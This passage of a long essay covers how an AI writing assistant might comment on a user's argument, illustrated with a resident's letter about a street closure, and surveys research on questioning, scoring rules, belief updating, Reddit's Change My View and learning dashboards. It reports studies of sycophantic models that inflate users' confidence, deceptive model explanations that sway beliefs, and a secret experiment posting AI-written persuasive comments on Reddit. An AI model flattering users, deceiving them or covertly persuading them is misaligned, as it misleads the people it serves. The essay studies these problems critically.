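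Most of these rules suit feedback on reasoning, but the model also had to avoid implying that any way of working was better than another, because the researchers wanted to see what people would choose, not whether they would obey an experimenter. A comment on an argument can't be quite as neutral, because pointing out an unanswered objection implies that it may deserve an answer, but the comment can still let the writer decide whether it does.

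The message that Maier and colleagues suggest for real products breaks several of their own rules. In their example, an assistant tells a student how many calculus problems it has solved for her that week, warns that she is getting less practice for the exam, and offers some exercises. This message may be good, but they tested a different kind.

### Telling people or asking them

A comment can state a problem or ask a question that leads the user to look for it. In Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), just over 200 people judged whether statements were logically sound. Some received an AI system's explanation, some a question, and others no feedback. The questions made people better at recognising flawed statements than either alternative did. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that the questions also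 increased people's desire to check other sources.

Suppose the resident's neighbour argues that the closure can't hurt the shops, because most shopkeepers on another closed street saw no drop in sales. An assistant could explain that one street doesn't prove the point. Or it could ask, "If most shops on one street kept their sales, does it follow that these will?" To answer, the resident has to compare the two streets herself.

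Danry and colleagues' participants judged statements that someone else had written, and they had the AI's help while doing so. The experiment doesn't show that questions help people find faults in their own arguments, which they have more reason to defend, or that the benefit lasts once the questions stop. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique to product designers. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance on AI can backfire, and advises testing them with the product's users.

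Explanations can also teach people if they address the mistake a person is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that showed how an AI system's reasoning differed from a likely human answer. They improved people's own skill at the task more than ordinary explanations of the AI's choice did, without making their decisions less accurate. In the main street example, an assistant might explain that people often expect shops to lose customers who arrive by car, but that the effect on sales also depends on how many new customers come on foot. Someone who had never thought of this would learn more from being told than from being asked what she had overlooked.

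A wrong explanation can be convincing. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), 589 people judged news headlines with help from an AI system. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and they strengthened belief in false headlines more than a wrong label with no explanation. The researchers made the explanations deceptive on purpose, but an assistant can also explain an honest mistake fluently. A user can't easily reject a mistaken comment unless it refers to something she can check.

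*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes) describes a tool that maps the claims and evidence in an essay and looks for places where the evidence doesn't support the claim. One version marks these places in red and explains them. The other is a chatbot that asks about one part of the argument at a time, such as how a particular reason supports a particular claim. The chatbot adds a reminder to fix a problem only after the writer has put it into her own words.

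In a pilot, three people used the red markings and four used the chatbot. Those with the markings found the flaws clear, though one called the tool complex. One chatbot user said it "let me think for myself", while another complained that it had asked about something the next few sentences already answered. Seven people are too few to show which version works better, but that complaint points to a weakness in the chatbot. It has already classified the argument as flawed, but doesn't show the writer that verdict while she tries to find the flaw. If the verdict is wrong, she is searching for a flaw that isn't there. On a sample of 100 simple logical pairs, the model behind the tool judged validity correctly 87% of the time, and real essays are probably harder.

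Many people also prefer direct advice. In *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026), five professionals who make business decisions compared styles of guidance. Four preferred direct recommendations, one preferred questions, and none wanted provocative challenges, which they found confrontational and vague. One of the four said that a concrete next step saved time and felt like collaboration. Participants in Tian and colleagues' house-price study also mostly preferred plain recommendations, although these made them more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which style helps them think, but they still matter because users will turn off a feature that annoys them.

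Chang and colleagues then built a system that breaks a decision into parts, such as its purpose and assumptions, and links the claims to evidence. When 13 people tried both this system and ChatGPT 5 Pro, raters who didn't know which tool each person had used preferred the written reasons produced with the new system. The system also displays nine coloured icons beside each part of the reasoning, for qualities such as clarity, logic and fairness. In the researchers' illustration, a student sees a red icon, clicks a button that rewrites the passage for him and approves the result, and the icon turns green. Reading and agreeing with the new wording has some value, but he could have got the green icon without reading it. We also can't tell from the blind ratings whether people reasoned better or the system supplied better text.

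Designers who want a wider range of questions can start from *Questions* (2025), which sorts questions for decision-makers into a taxonomy based partly on Socratic questioning. The assistant should ask only questions it can't already answer, such as why the resident distrusts the survey. If its point is that the survey covered only independent shops, it should say so instead of hinting until she guesses. If no answer would lead the assistant to drop its point, the question is a criticism, and most users will hear it as one.

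### When to comment

Critical Inker analyses the essay only when the writer asks, and gives no feedback while they are typing. Hugenroth and colleagues didn't test this timing themselves, but they cite research suggesting that frequent interruptions make it harder to compose a first draft. The research they cite also suggests that immediate feedback suits step-by-step procedures, while delayed feedback does more for deeper understanding. Maier and colleagues showed their comments between problems, and Butler returned her pupils' work just before they began new tasks. In both experiments, people could use the feedback almost at once without interrupting a task.

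The best time to comment on the resident's letter is probably after she has a full draft and before she sends it. If the assistant objects as soon as she types "surveys can prove anything", it will interrupt her when she might have been about to justify the claim. Once the letter has gone to the council, it is too late for her to revise it. A button marked "Check my argument" would let her choose the moment, and a comment she has asked for is less likely to feel like pressure. But people who never press the button may need it most, so the assistant might also offer a check once, when she asks it to polish the final version.

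The assistant should raise some problems immediately. If she has misread the proposal and thinks it bans deliveries as well as private cars, the assistant should tell her before she writes three paragraphs based on the mistake. Holding back a factual correction for the sake of her independence would waste her time.

Waiting also has a drawback, because an hour after she dismissed the survey, the resident may not remember why she did. Quoting her words to her can help if the quotation is short and doesn't sound accusatory.

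Even a well-timed comment can fail if it comes with six others. Critical Inker's chatbot deals with one argument at a time to avoid overwhelming the writer. It also shows a progress bar for all the issues it has found, which could tempt people to clear the list instead of thinking about the hardest issue. For a one-page letter, one comment will often be enough. The assistant should choose the point most likely to change the conclusion, even if others are easier to fix.

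### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users or praise them more than the facts justify. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, in one of which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who dealt with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers as better.

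The pattern is similar in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. After a short conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as biased. The increase in certainty came from the one-sided facts the agreeable chatbot presented, while its compliments mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. So removing phrases such as "Great point!" would not be enough to stop an assistant from making the resident overconfident.

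The models in these experiments are more than a year old, and newer ones may flatter less, but that wouldn't change how people respond when a model does flatter them. Flattery is especially harmful in feedback on reasoning. If an assistant tells the resident that she is right about the shops, she can still wonder whether it has checked, but telling her that she has weighed the evidence fairly gives her a reason to stop checking.

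Too much praise also makes praise useless as information. Suppose that half of all letters deal well with the main objection. An honest assistant praises 80% of those letters for it and, by mistake, 10% of the others. When a user gets this praise, the chance that she has earned it is:

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) = 89%

A flattering assistant praises 95% of the good letters and 85% of the rest. The chance is then:

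0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%

The chance was 50% before any feedback, so the second assistant has told her almost nothing. She will probably still feel reassured, and a user who has worked hard on the objection can no longer learn that the work succeeded.

In the reward experiments, positive feedback generally raised people's interest in a task, so praise can be useful. The assistant should praise something specific the user did, such as "You explained why the surveyed street differs from yours", and only when the text contains it. It should avoid general praise such as "This is a thoughtful, balanced letter", which could be said of almost any letter.

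Designers can test for flattery by reversing the conclusion. They could write a second letter that has the same gap in its reasoning as the first, but supports the closure and dismisses a survey of shopkeepers who lost sales, and present each letter to the assistant as the work of a user who believes it. If the assistant points out the gap only in the letter it disagrees with, it is judging the opinion. If it praises both letters, it is flattering users whatever they believe. It may also help to have a fresh copy of the model write the comment from only the letter and the evidence, because models drift towards whatever view they have just read.

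Users' ratings won't reveal the problem, because people in both sets of experiments liked the agreeable system. A company that keeps whichever comments get the most thumbs-up will select for flattery, even if no one intends it. Making the assistant disagree by default doesn't solve the problem either. A chatbot that always challenges people can lower their confidence even when the evidence supports it, and a resident with a good reason for distrusting the survey shouldn't have to keep defending that reason indefinitely.

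### Three versions of one comment

The resident has now finished her draft. It predicts that the closure will reduce the shops' sales and doesn't mention the survey. She has asked the assistant to check her argument. A poor comment would be:

> "Great letter! You clearly care about your community. But you tend to ignore evidence that doesn't suit you, so try to be more open-minded."

The praise has nothing to do with her reasoning. The criticism describes her character based on one remark, which may lead her to defend herself instead of looking at the survey again. She can't act on the advice because it doesn't specify which evidence she has ignored. The easiest way for her to please the assistant would be to add "I understand that others disagree".

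This version is better:

> "You set the survey aside without saying what was wrong with it, and stayed at 80%. You should deal with it before you send the letter."

The comment is now about something she did, which she can scroll up to check, and it no longer includes empty praise or a judgement of her character. But "stayed at 80%" implies that an open-minded person would have changed the number, and she may have a sound reason not to. She could also satisfy the assistant by typing 70%. "You should" turns a check she asked for into an instruction. The comment also implies that she has no answer to the survey, when the assistant knows only that she hasn't given one.

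A good comment might be:

> "You predict that sales will fall, but you don't mention the survey in which most shopkeepers on a closed street reported no drop. Does that street differ from yours in a way that matters, or is there a problem with the survey? A councillor who has read the survey may ask about this."

The first sentence describes the draft, which keeps her attention on the letter. It also repeats the survey's finding so she needn't search the conversation for it. The question is genuine because the assistant doesn't know how she would answer, and it names two places to look without suggesting that she will find anything there. The comment leaves out her 80% confidence because she can decide whether to revise it once she has thought about the survey. The last sentence gives her a reason to care based on her own goal of persuading the council.

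The comment is longer than the other two, and a user in a hurry might want only its first sentence, but it is harder to game. She could ask the assistant to write a reply to the survey for her, but a plausible reply has to mention some difference between the streets. She would at least have to decide whether to present that reply as her own.

If she answers that the surveyed street has an underground station and hers has one bus an hour, the assistant should accept this as a relevant difference and offer to help her add it to the letter. It shouldn't raise another objection just to keep her thinking. If she answers that she still doesn't trust surveys, it can point out once that the same distrust would apply equally to a survey that supported her, and then help her finish the letter.

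## Encouraging honest changes of mind

The resident may read the comment on her draft, go back to the survey and change her mind. Counting such changes to encourage open-mindedness would reward people for changing their minds without good reason, or for merely saying that they had. A safer design makes it easy for users to give an honest estimate, whether or not it has changed. A score can work for forecasts with known outcomes, because under some scoring rules people do best by reporting what they believe, but few everyday arguments have such outcomes.

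### Why a count of changed minds is a bad target

A user who holds firm against a weak objection is reasoning well. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes a dispute among philosophers about how far she should move even when the person objecting is as well informed as she is. Suppose the resident puts the chance of a fall in sales at 80%, and her neighbour, who has read the same survey, puts it at 40%. Adam Elga argues that she should give an equally competent person's opinion the same weight as her own, which might bring her to about 60%. Thomas Kelly argues that she has already taken the survey into account, so treating her neighbour's reading of it as further evidence could count the survey twice. Designing a product to give credit for revising would mean adopting Elga's position.

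The same evidence can also move people toward opposite conclusions. Freeborn and colleagues cite polls from September 2018, when Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified to the US Senate about her allegation that he had assaulted her. Before the hearing, 42% of people were unsure whom to believe. Days later, only 22% were unsure, while the share who believed her had risen from 32% to 45% and the share who believed him from 26% to 33%. Partisanship probably explains much of this, but Freeborn's earlier mathematical work shows that people with different background beliefs can move apart on the same evidence even if they all update correctly. Simply counting changes of mind would credit everyone who moved, in either direction, and no one who had a good reason not to.

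People can also report a change of mind they haven't had. A user could end with a lower number than she believes, or start with a higher one. If the resident says 95% when she believes 80%, she can lower her answer to 80% later and earn credit without reconsidering anything.

If an assistant counted how often users changed their minds, most of the changes would be towards something it had said, because it usually supplies the objections itself. Rewarding those changes is a form of persuasion, whatever the designers intended. Once the count became a target, it would be subject to Goodhart's law, because the easiest way to raise it would be to make the assistant more persuasive.

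### What Reddit's deltas record

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, someone posts an opinion with reasons, and others argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards its writer a "delta" and explains what changed and why. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes a leaderboard of the deltas each user has earned. Because the points go to the persuader, posters have little to gain by awarding a delta, which probably makes deltas more honest than a badge for open-mindedness would be.

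Most posters on Change My View don't award any deltas. Tan and colleagues found none in about 70% of the busier discussions. *Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View* (Priniski and Horne, 2018) reports roughly two deltas for every 400 comments in 500 of the forum's top threads, but warns that some people may change their minds without awarding one.

Other deltas mark very small changes, because the forum's rules count a partial change of view. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish people who abandon an opinion, people who modify it and people who only concede a good point, but a delta looks the same in each case. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) describes a poster who gave deltas to three replies, one of which suggested that large and small businesses would be hard to define clearly. That point may be useful, but the poster could have accepted it without changing their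 opinion of either kind of business.

Deltas also don't always reward better reasons. Tan and colleagues compared pairs of similar replies to the same post, only one of which had earned a delta, and could predict which one 60% of the time from length alone. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. The researchers don't claim that length or an early start caused the success, but it is odd for a measure of open-mindedness to correlate with either.

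Studies disagree about whether evidence helps earn deltas. Priniski and Horne found more deltas in threads with more links and statistics. Freeborn and colleagues, who had a language model label individual replies, found that logic and evidence slightly lowered the predicted chance of a delta, while conceding a point raised it most and showing empathy also raised it. Both results can be true, because a thread full of links may attract deltas for other reasons, such as a better-informed crowd. Conceding a point can narrow an argument to what people really disagree about, so it isn't necessarily a trick.

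It is also hard to tell from someone's writing whether they are open to persuasion. Tan and colleagues showed people two original posts and asked which writer had changed their mind, and the participants did no better than chance. Freeborn and colleagues asked two now-dated Llama models to forecast partway through a discussion whether it would end in a delta. Even after adjustment, the forecasts scored slightly worse than a simple reference forecast. This is another reason for an assistant not to call a user closed-minded.

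Some deltas seem to reflect real changes. *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues, 2023) followed about 29,000 of the forum's users, roughly half of whom had awarded a delta. After reporting a change of opinion, people were more likely to join or leave certain political communities; for example, they were roughly 20% more likely to leave a forum for Donald Trump's supporters. People already drifting away from that forum may have been more willing to award a delta, so the study can't show that changing their minds made them leave.

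An experiment at the University of Zurich shows what can happen when someone tries to maximise deltas. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView. For each post, their system drafted 16 replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that 17% of the comments based on the post alone earned a delta, as did 18% of those that also used guesses about the poster's age, politics and other characteristics, compared with 3% of human comments. Comments from a model trained to imitate past delta-winning comments did less well than the other AI comments, at 9%.

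The researchers measured whether the comments persuaded people, but not whether people's new opinions were better supported. The forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorised, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the lead researcher a warning. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). A product team with a target for changed minds could end up building a similar system without secrecy, by keeping whichever replies changed users' minds most often.

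### Scoring forecasts so that honesty pays

Forecasts with known outcomes allow a better kind of score. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true belief. A widely used example is the Brier score, introduced in 1950 for weather forecasting. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

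Suppose the resident believes there is a 70% chance that the shops' sales will fall. She could report 70%, hedge at 50% or claim to be certain.

| Report | Penalty if sales fall (70% likely) | Penalty if they don't (30% likely) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Honesty does best here, and a little algebra shows that it always does. If p is her true belief and r is the number she reports, then:

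Expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is 0.21 when p is 0.7, and she can't reduce it by reporting a different number. The term (r − p)² is the extra penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p.

The squaring is essential because penalizing the unsquared gap between report and outcome would teach her to exaggerate, though that rule looks just as fair. Under it, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

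The Brier score also rewards honesty about changes of mind. If the survey lowers her real belief from 80% to 65%, her expected penalty for reporting 65% is 0.2275. If she stays at 80% out of pride, or drops to 50% to look open-minded, her expected penalty is 0.25. The difference is small, so someone who badly wants to look open-minded may accept the higher penalty.

Prizes for the highest rank remove this incentive. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports a number above 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. Exaggerating makes her expected Brier score worse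 but quadruples her chance of the prize.

Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, said that he modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without an element of chance can always make honesty the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better forecasts have better odds of winning. A private feature can avoid the problem more simply by not ranking anyone.

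Most everyday arguments, including those about fairness, never produce an outcome to score. Even the resident's forecast about sales can't be scored until she settles which shops count, over what period, and whether a fall of 1% is enough. If the council rejects the closure, there will be no outcome to check it against. If the closure goes ahead and sales fall, the cause may be a new supermarket, so her forecast could come true even if she was wrong about the closure's effect.

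### How much beliefs should move

Even before an outcome is known, a designer can check whether people's estimates move by a reasonable amount. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive such a test from the behaviour of a Bayesian, someone who updates her beliefs as probability theory requires. If a Bayesian at 80% expected the next piece of evidence to lower her estimate on average, she would already be below 80%. She can expect her estimate to change, but the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out.

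The test compares two quantities. Movement is the square of each change in belief, added up over time. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when someone is sure. Suppose a belief moves from p to a new value q. Because the average value of q must equal p, the average squared movement works out as:

Average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p²

The average reduction in uncertainty is:

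p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p²

If a Bayesian's starting belief is correct, the squared changes in her belief add up, on average, to the fall in her uncertainty. If she starts at 0.8 and eventually learns the answer, her uncertainty falls from 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2) to zero, so the squared changes must add up to 0.16 on average. If she never learns the answer, some uncertainty remains on average, and the average total is smaller.

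Suppose the resident is 80% confident before she reads the survey, and thinks the survey is equally likely to lower her confidence to 65% or raise it to 95%. Later she learns what happened to sales.

| Her estimates | Outcome | Chance | Total squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, then 65% | Sales fall | 32.5% | 0.145 |
| 80%, then 65% | Sales don't fall | 17.5% | 0.445 |
| 80%, then 95% | Sales fall | 47.5% | 0.025 |
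| 80%, then 95% | Sales don't fall | 2.5% | 0.925 |

The average movement, weighted by how likely each row is, is 0.16. But a single flawless reasoner's movement could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.925, depending on the survey result and what happened to the shops, so a grade based on movement would mostly reflect luck.

Augenblick and Rabin calculate how extreme one person's record must be to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a Bayesian would not have produced it. By one of their formulas, someone who starts at 80% would need a total movement of about 2.2, which would take seven full swings between 80% and 20%. They also prove that too little movement on one question can never rule out a Bayesian, because evidence sometimes arrives in tiny steps that all point the same way. So the test can't identify one stubborn person, which is probably the use a designer would most want for it.

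The test is more useful for a large group, where luck tends to even out. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement in the forecasts than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who changed their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do the same on others, which suggests a stable trait. That is a reason to study people across many questions, but it doesn't show which of their changes were mistakes.

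Excess movement in a group may come from overconfident starting estimates rather than bad updating. Suppose people say 80% about events that happen only 60% of the time, and keep that estimate until the outcome is known. Their squared movement will average 0.28 instead of 0.16. Errors can also cancel out when some members of a group overreact and others barely move. A company could therefore use the test to find out whether a new feature makes its users' estimates move more than they should, but a personal "updating score" would have no sound basis.

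The assistant's own reasoning may need a similar check. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a language model's initial belief predicted which way that belief moved as the model reasoned. A Bayesian's initial belief would not predict this. In tests on forecasts, reviews of academic papers and questions from r/ChangeMyView, entrenchment was widespread, meaning that beliefs tended to shift further towards whichever side the model had started on. Where the right answers were known, more entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so a designer would have to repeat the test on a current one. He and colleagues also stress that a justified shift is hard to distinguish from a biased one in a single example.

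### What helps people update

Feedback should help people judge how strong the evidence is, rather than urge everyone to change their views more. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The resident may need to change her view less than she is inclined to after hearing one shopkeeper's story, and more after seeing sales records from thirty closed streets.

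Short training can make people's forecasts more accurate. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes its success to training, teamwork, the selection of top forecasters and better ways of combining forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested the training separately. The training took less than an hour, and in each of four years it lowered Brier scores, which penalize inaccurate forecasts, by 6 to 11% compared with a control group.

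In *Better forecasting*, Collins explains that some forecasters learned probabilistic reasoning while others learned to develop scenarios, which included questioning their assumptions and imagining the best and worst cases. An assistant could teach either method in a few minutes before a user makes a forecast. But these forecasters had volunteered for a tournament on world events, and may have been keener to learn than someone who wants help with a letter.

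The forecasters also got feedback that most people who argue never get, because their questions had answers and the project scored their forecasts. Both the trained and untrained groups were scored, so the gain from training doesn't show how much the scores helped. Practice may have helped too. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that the best forecasters saw forecasting as a skill that needed deliberate practice.

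The same article found that people who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate. Frequent updates can be small, so this is compatible with Augenblick and Rabin's finding that forecasters moved too much. One jump from 80% to 60% has a squared movement of 0.04, while four steps of 5 points total 0.01. The correlation doesn't justify rewarding users for frequent updates, however. Good forecasters probably update often because they follow the news, and someone rewarded for each update could change her forecast every morning without reading any news.

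Holding people accountable may also improve their judgement. They can be asked to answer for their results (outcome accountability) or to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability). Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and asked whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. They concluded that it encourages self-critical thought mainly when people know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they can simply agree with them. An assistant should therefore ask the resident for her estimate and reasons before giving its own view.

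Where an outcome will eventually be known, it makes sense to return to it as well as asking users about their reasoning. Asking about reasoning seems natural because a good argument can still lead to a wrong forecast, but someone who only has to explain her reasoning can become good at explaining and never discover that her forecasts are poor. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, points out blind spots in the experiments that favour holding people accountable for process. In later forecasting tournaments, people who were accountable for both process and outcome were more accurate than those accountable for process alone.

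Prompts to "consider the opposite" are the easiest of these methods to build into an assistant. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested them in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The prompts reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. People who already believe they are being fair may not know what else to do when told to be fair, whereas imagining the opposite result gives them a definite task.

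The method can also weaken anchoring, in which a figure people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that a figure influenced experts less when they listed arguments against it. The resident's first estimate of 80% could act as an anchor when the assistant asks her again, and a percentage from the assistant certainly could. Asking why her number might be wrong could help with either. But the question pushes people away from their current view, so an assistant that asks it only of people who oppose the closure is campaigning for the closure.

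### A private estimate for the main street

Suppose the assistant had offered the resident a private estimate when she first mentioned the shops. It would begin by helping her to state a claim that someone could check, such as "the shops' total sales will be lower in the year after the closure than in the year before". She would then give her confidence and her main reason, and only afterwards see the survey, along with any good evidence on the other side. Her record might look like this:

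| Entry | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 80%. Many customers drive in from the villages. |
| After the evidence | 65%. Most shops on the other street kept their sales, but that street has an underground station. |
| What would change it again | If shops also kept their sales on a closed street with few buses, I'd go down to 50%. |
| When to check | When the council publishes sales figures for the first year |

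Between the two estimates, the assistant could ask, "Suppose sales don't fall. What would be the most likely explanation?" It would ask a user who expected no fall to suppose that sales do fall and explain why.

Keeping the first estimate should be as easy as changing it. If the assistant asks for a reason after only one of these choices, people in a hurry will make the other to avoid the question. So it should ask everyone the same optional question, such as "What is your estimate now, and why?" The assistant shouldn't congratulate the resident on moving to 65%, because that would be flattery and would tell her which answer was preferred. "Still 80%, because nobody can get here by train" is just as good an entry.

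Showing her the original reason next to the original number also helps. Albarracin, Wallace and colleagues observe in *How Judgments Change Following Comparison of Current and Prior Information* that people often change their judgements superficially, without considering what they knew before. If the resident sees only "80%", she may lower it a little because the survey is fresh in her mind. If she also sees her point about the villages, she can ask whether the survey is relevant to it.

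The entry about what would change her mind again is useful because she writes it before she knows what she will find. If she later comes across a street with few buses where the shops did well, she will find it harder to explain away. She can still decide that the street is a poor comparison, but she will notice that she has changed her standard. If she can't think of anything that would change her mind, the assistant can leave the entry blank. Some questions depend on values that no survey could settle, and requiring an answer would only push her to invent one.

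The later check needs careful wording, because one outcome can make a sensible change look foolish. If sales fall, her revised estimate of 65% gets a Brier penalty of about 0.12, while her original 80% would have got 0.04, so she would have scored better by ignoring the survey. If sales hold up, the penalties are 0.42 and 0.64, and the revision looks wise, even though her reasoning was the same. The assistant should therefore leave out the score, show her the sales figures next to her own notes, and ask whether her reasons held up. She might learn that sales did fall, but that most of the lost customers lived in town rather than driving in from the villages.

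If the council abandons the plan, there will be no figures to check. The assistant could still ask once whether she found a street like the one she described, and then delete the reminder.

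## Summarising a user's reasoning over weeks or months

A comment on one letter can't show the resident whether she often dismisses surveys or did it once on a busy afternoon. A monthly summary might, but it could also turn a few hasty remarks into a description of what kind of thinker she is. The closest evidence comes from education, where showing students their own data has often led them to do more, with little sign that they learned more. The safest summary is probably a few sentences that point to dated examples she can check and suggest one thing to try. It should leave out trend lines and comparisons with other users.

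### What learning dashboards have achieved

A learning dashboard shows learners data about their own activity or progress, such as how often they log in or how their marks compare with the class average. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2023), in *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?*, reviewed 38 studies of how these dashboards affect students. They planned to pool the results, but too few studies had similar designs and reported enough statistics, so they listed the effects one by one.

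The list contains 34 effects on achievement, mostly grades and test scores. Fourteen were negligible (under 0.2 standard deviations) and twelve were small (0.2 to 0.5). One of the twelve was a loss, in vocabulary. The other eight were larger, but several have an obvious explanation other than the display. In one study the dashboard alerted teachers, who then helped the students, so the gain mostly measures the teachers' help. In another, the comparison group worked with pen and paper, while the dashboard group also had learning software, instruction from teachers and paced practice.

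Participation rose more, with medium or large effects in five of the nine studies that measured it. Doing more didn't always bring other benefits. In a study of 47 students, those with a dashboard about their reading read on more separate days (an effect of 0.89) and for longer (0.65), but their reading speed and motivation hardly differed from the other group's. Similarly, Etkin's participants read more pages when they could see a count, but their enjoyment did not increase.

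Six studies measured motivation, with modest and mixed results. In a randomised study of 72 students, those with a dashboard got better final grades than the control group (0.49). Their extrinsic motivation was also much higher (0.81), but their intrinsic motivation was about the same (−0.04). The motivation figures are very rough because they come from only 26 students. A product meant to make people care about reasoning for its own sake would need to raise intrinsic motivation rather than extrinsic motivation.

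Only nine of the 38 studies assigned students at random. Kaliisa and colleagues write that none was a well-powered controlled study with properly randomised samples, but this seems to conflict with the fact that they included a randomised trial of 3,188 people. That trial found a negligible effect on pass rates (0.09). Nearly all the large effects came from small samples, where chance is more likely to produce them.

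An earlier review, cited by Kaliisa and colleagues, covered 56 studies of tools meant to help students manage their own learning. Of these, 46% showed a positive effect on learning, but only four studies found benefits at all three stages of planning, doing the work and reflecting on it. A monthly summary of someone's reasoning mainly helps her reflect, and it is useful only if it affects how she approaches her next question.

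### Comparing people who look with people who don't

Many of the studies compared students who used a dashboard with students who didn't. This makes a useless dashboard look effective, because engaged students are more likely to open it. Suppose a course has 400 engaged students who average 75 and 600 less engaged students who average 60. The dashboard has no effect on anyone's marks, but 70% of the engaged students open it and only 10% of the others do. The students who open it then average about 72, and those who don't average about 63.

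| | Open the dashboard | Never open it |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged students (average 75) | 280 | 120 |
| Less engaged students (average 60) | 60 | 540 |
| Average mark of everyone in the column | 72.4 | 62.7 |

The dashboard's users are almost ten points ahead of non-users, but the dashboard caused none of that difference. A company could make the same mistake with a reasoning summary by crediting it for differences that were already there. Claude's Reflect page, for example, generates a recap only when a user opens the page, so the people who see one have already shown some interest in how they use AI.

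Giving a random half of the students access solves this problem but creates a smaller one. Some of those with access never look, and their results dilute the measured effect. If 34% of the group open the dashboard and it raises their marks by six points, the group's average rises by only about two. Some of the negligible effects in the review may therefore hide a modest benefit to the students who looked.

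### What critics object to, and how researchers reply

Jivet and colleagues titled their 2017 review of dashboards *Awareness is not enough*. A student who sees that she is behind still has to work out what to do about it. Kaliisa and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies in higher education which found that most dashboards for teachers also raised awareness but gave them little they could act on. The resident would have the same difficulty with a summary telling her that she "sometimes sets evidence aside".

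Another objection is that dashboards measure only what the platform happens to record. Visits to a course website are easy to log, so they are treated as a measure of learning, and a student who works hard from a printed book looks idle. An assistant has a fuller record than a website because it has the user's own words, but it still misses whatever she does elsewhere. Critics also worry that how people see themselves, or how their teachers see them, may change when a profile built from such records is taken to represent the whole person, and a profile of someone's thinking deserves at least as much caution as one of her attendance.

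Researchers who study dashboards concede much of this, but some argue that activity isn't always a crude substitute for learning. They hold that people build knowledge by talking to each other, so taking part in a discussion is part of what education is for, and an increase in participation counts as a result. That defence works for a class discussion about evidence but is much weaker for page views.

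Their other reply is that the studies were too poor to settle the matter. Kaliisa and colleagues criticise the field for relying on surveys, quizzes and course grades, which may miss deeper changes in how students learn. They also note that different displays suit different activities, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to how well a good one works. They recommend better comparisons and agreed ways of measuring attitudes and motivation. These are fair points, but they give a designer no reason to expect a benefit, and Kaliisa and colleagues themselves write of the potential of dashboards "if it at all exists".

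### Other people, one's own past or a chosen goal

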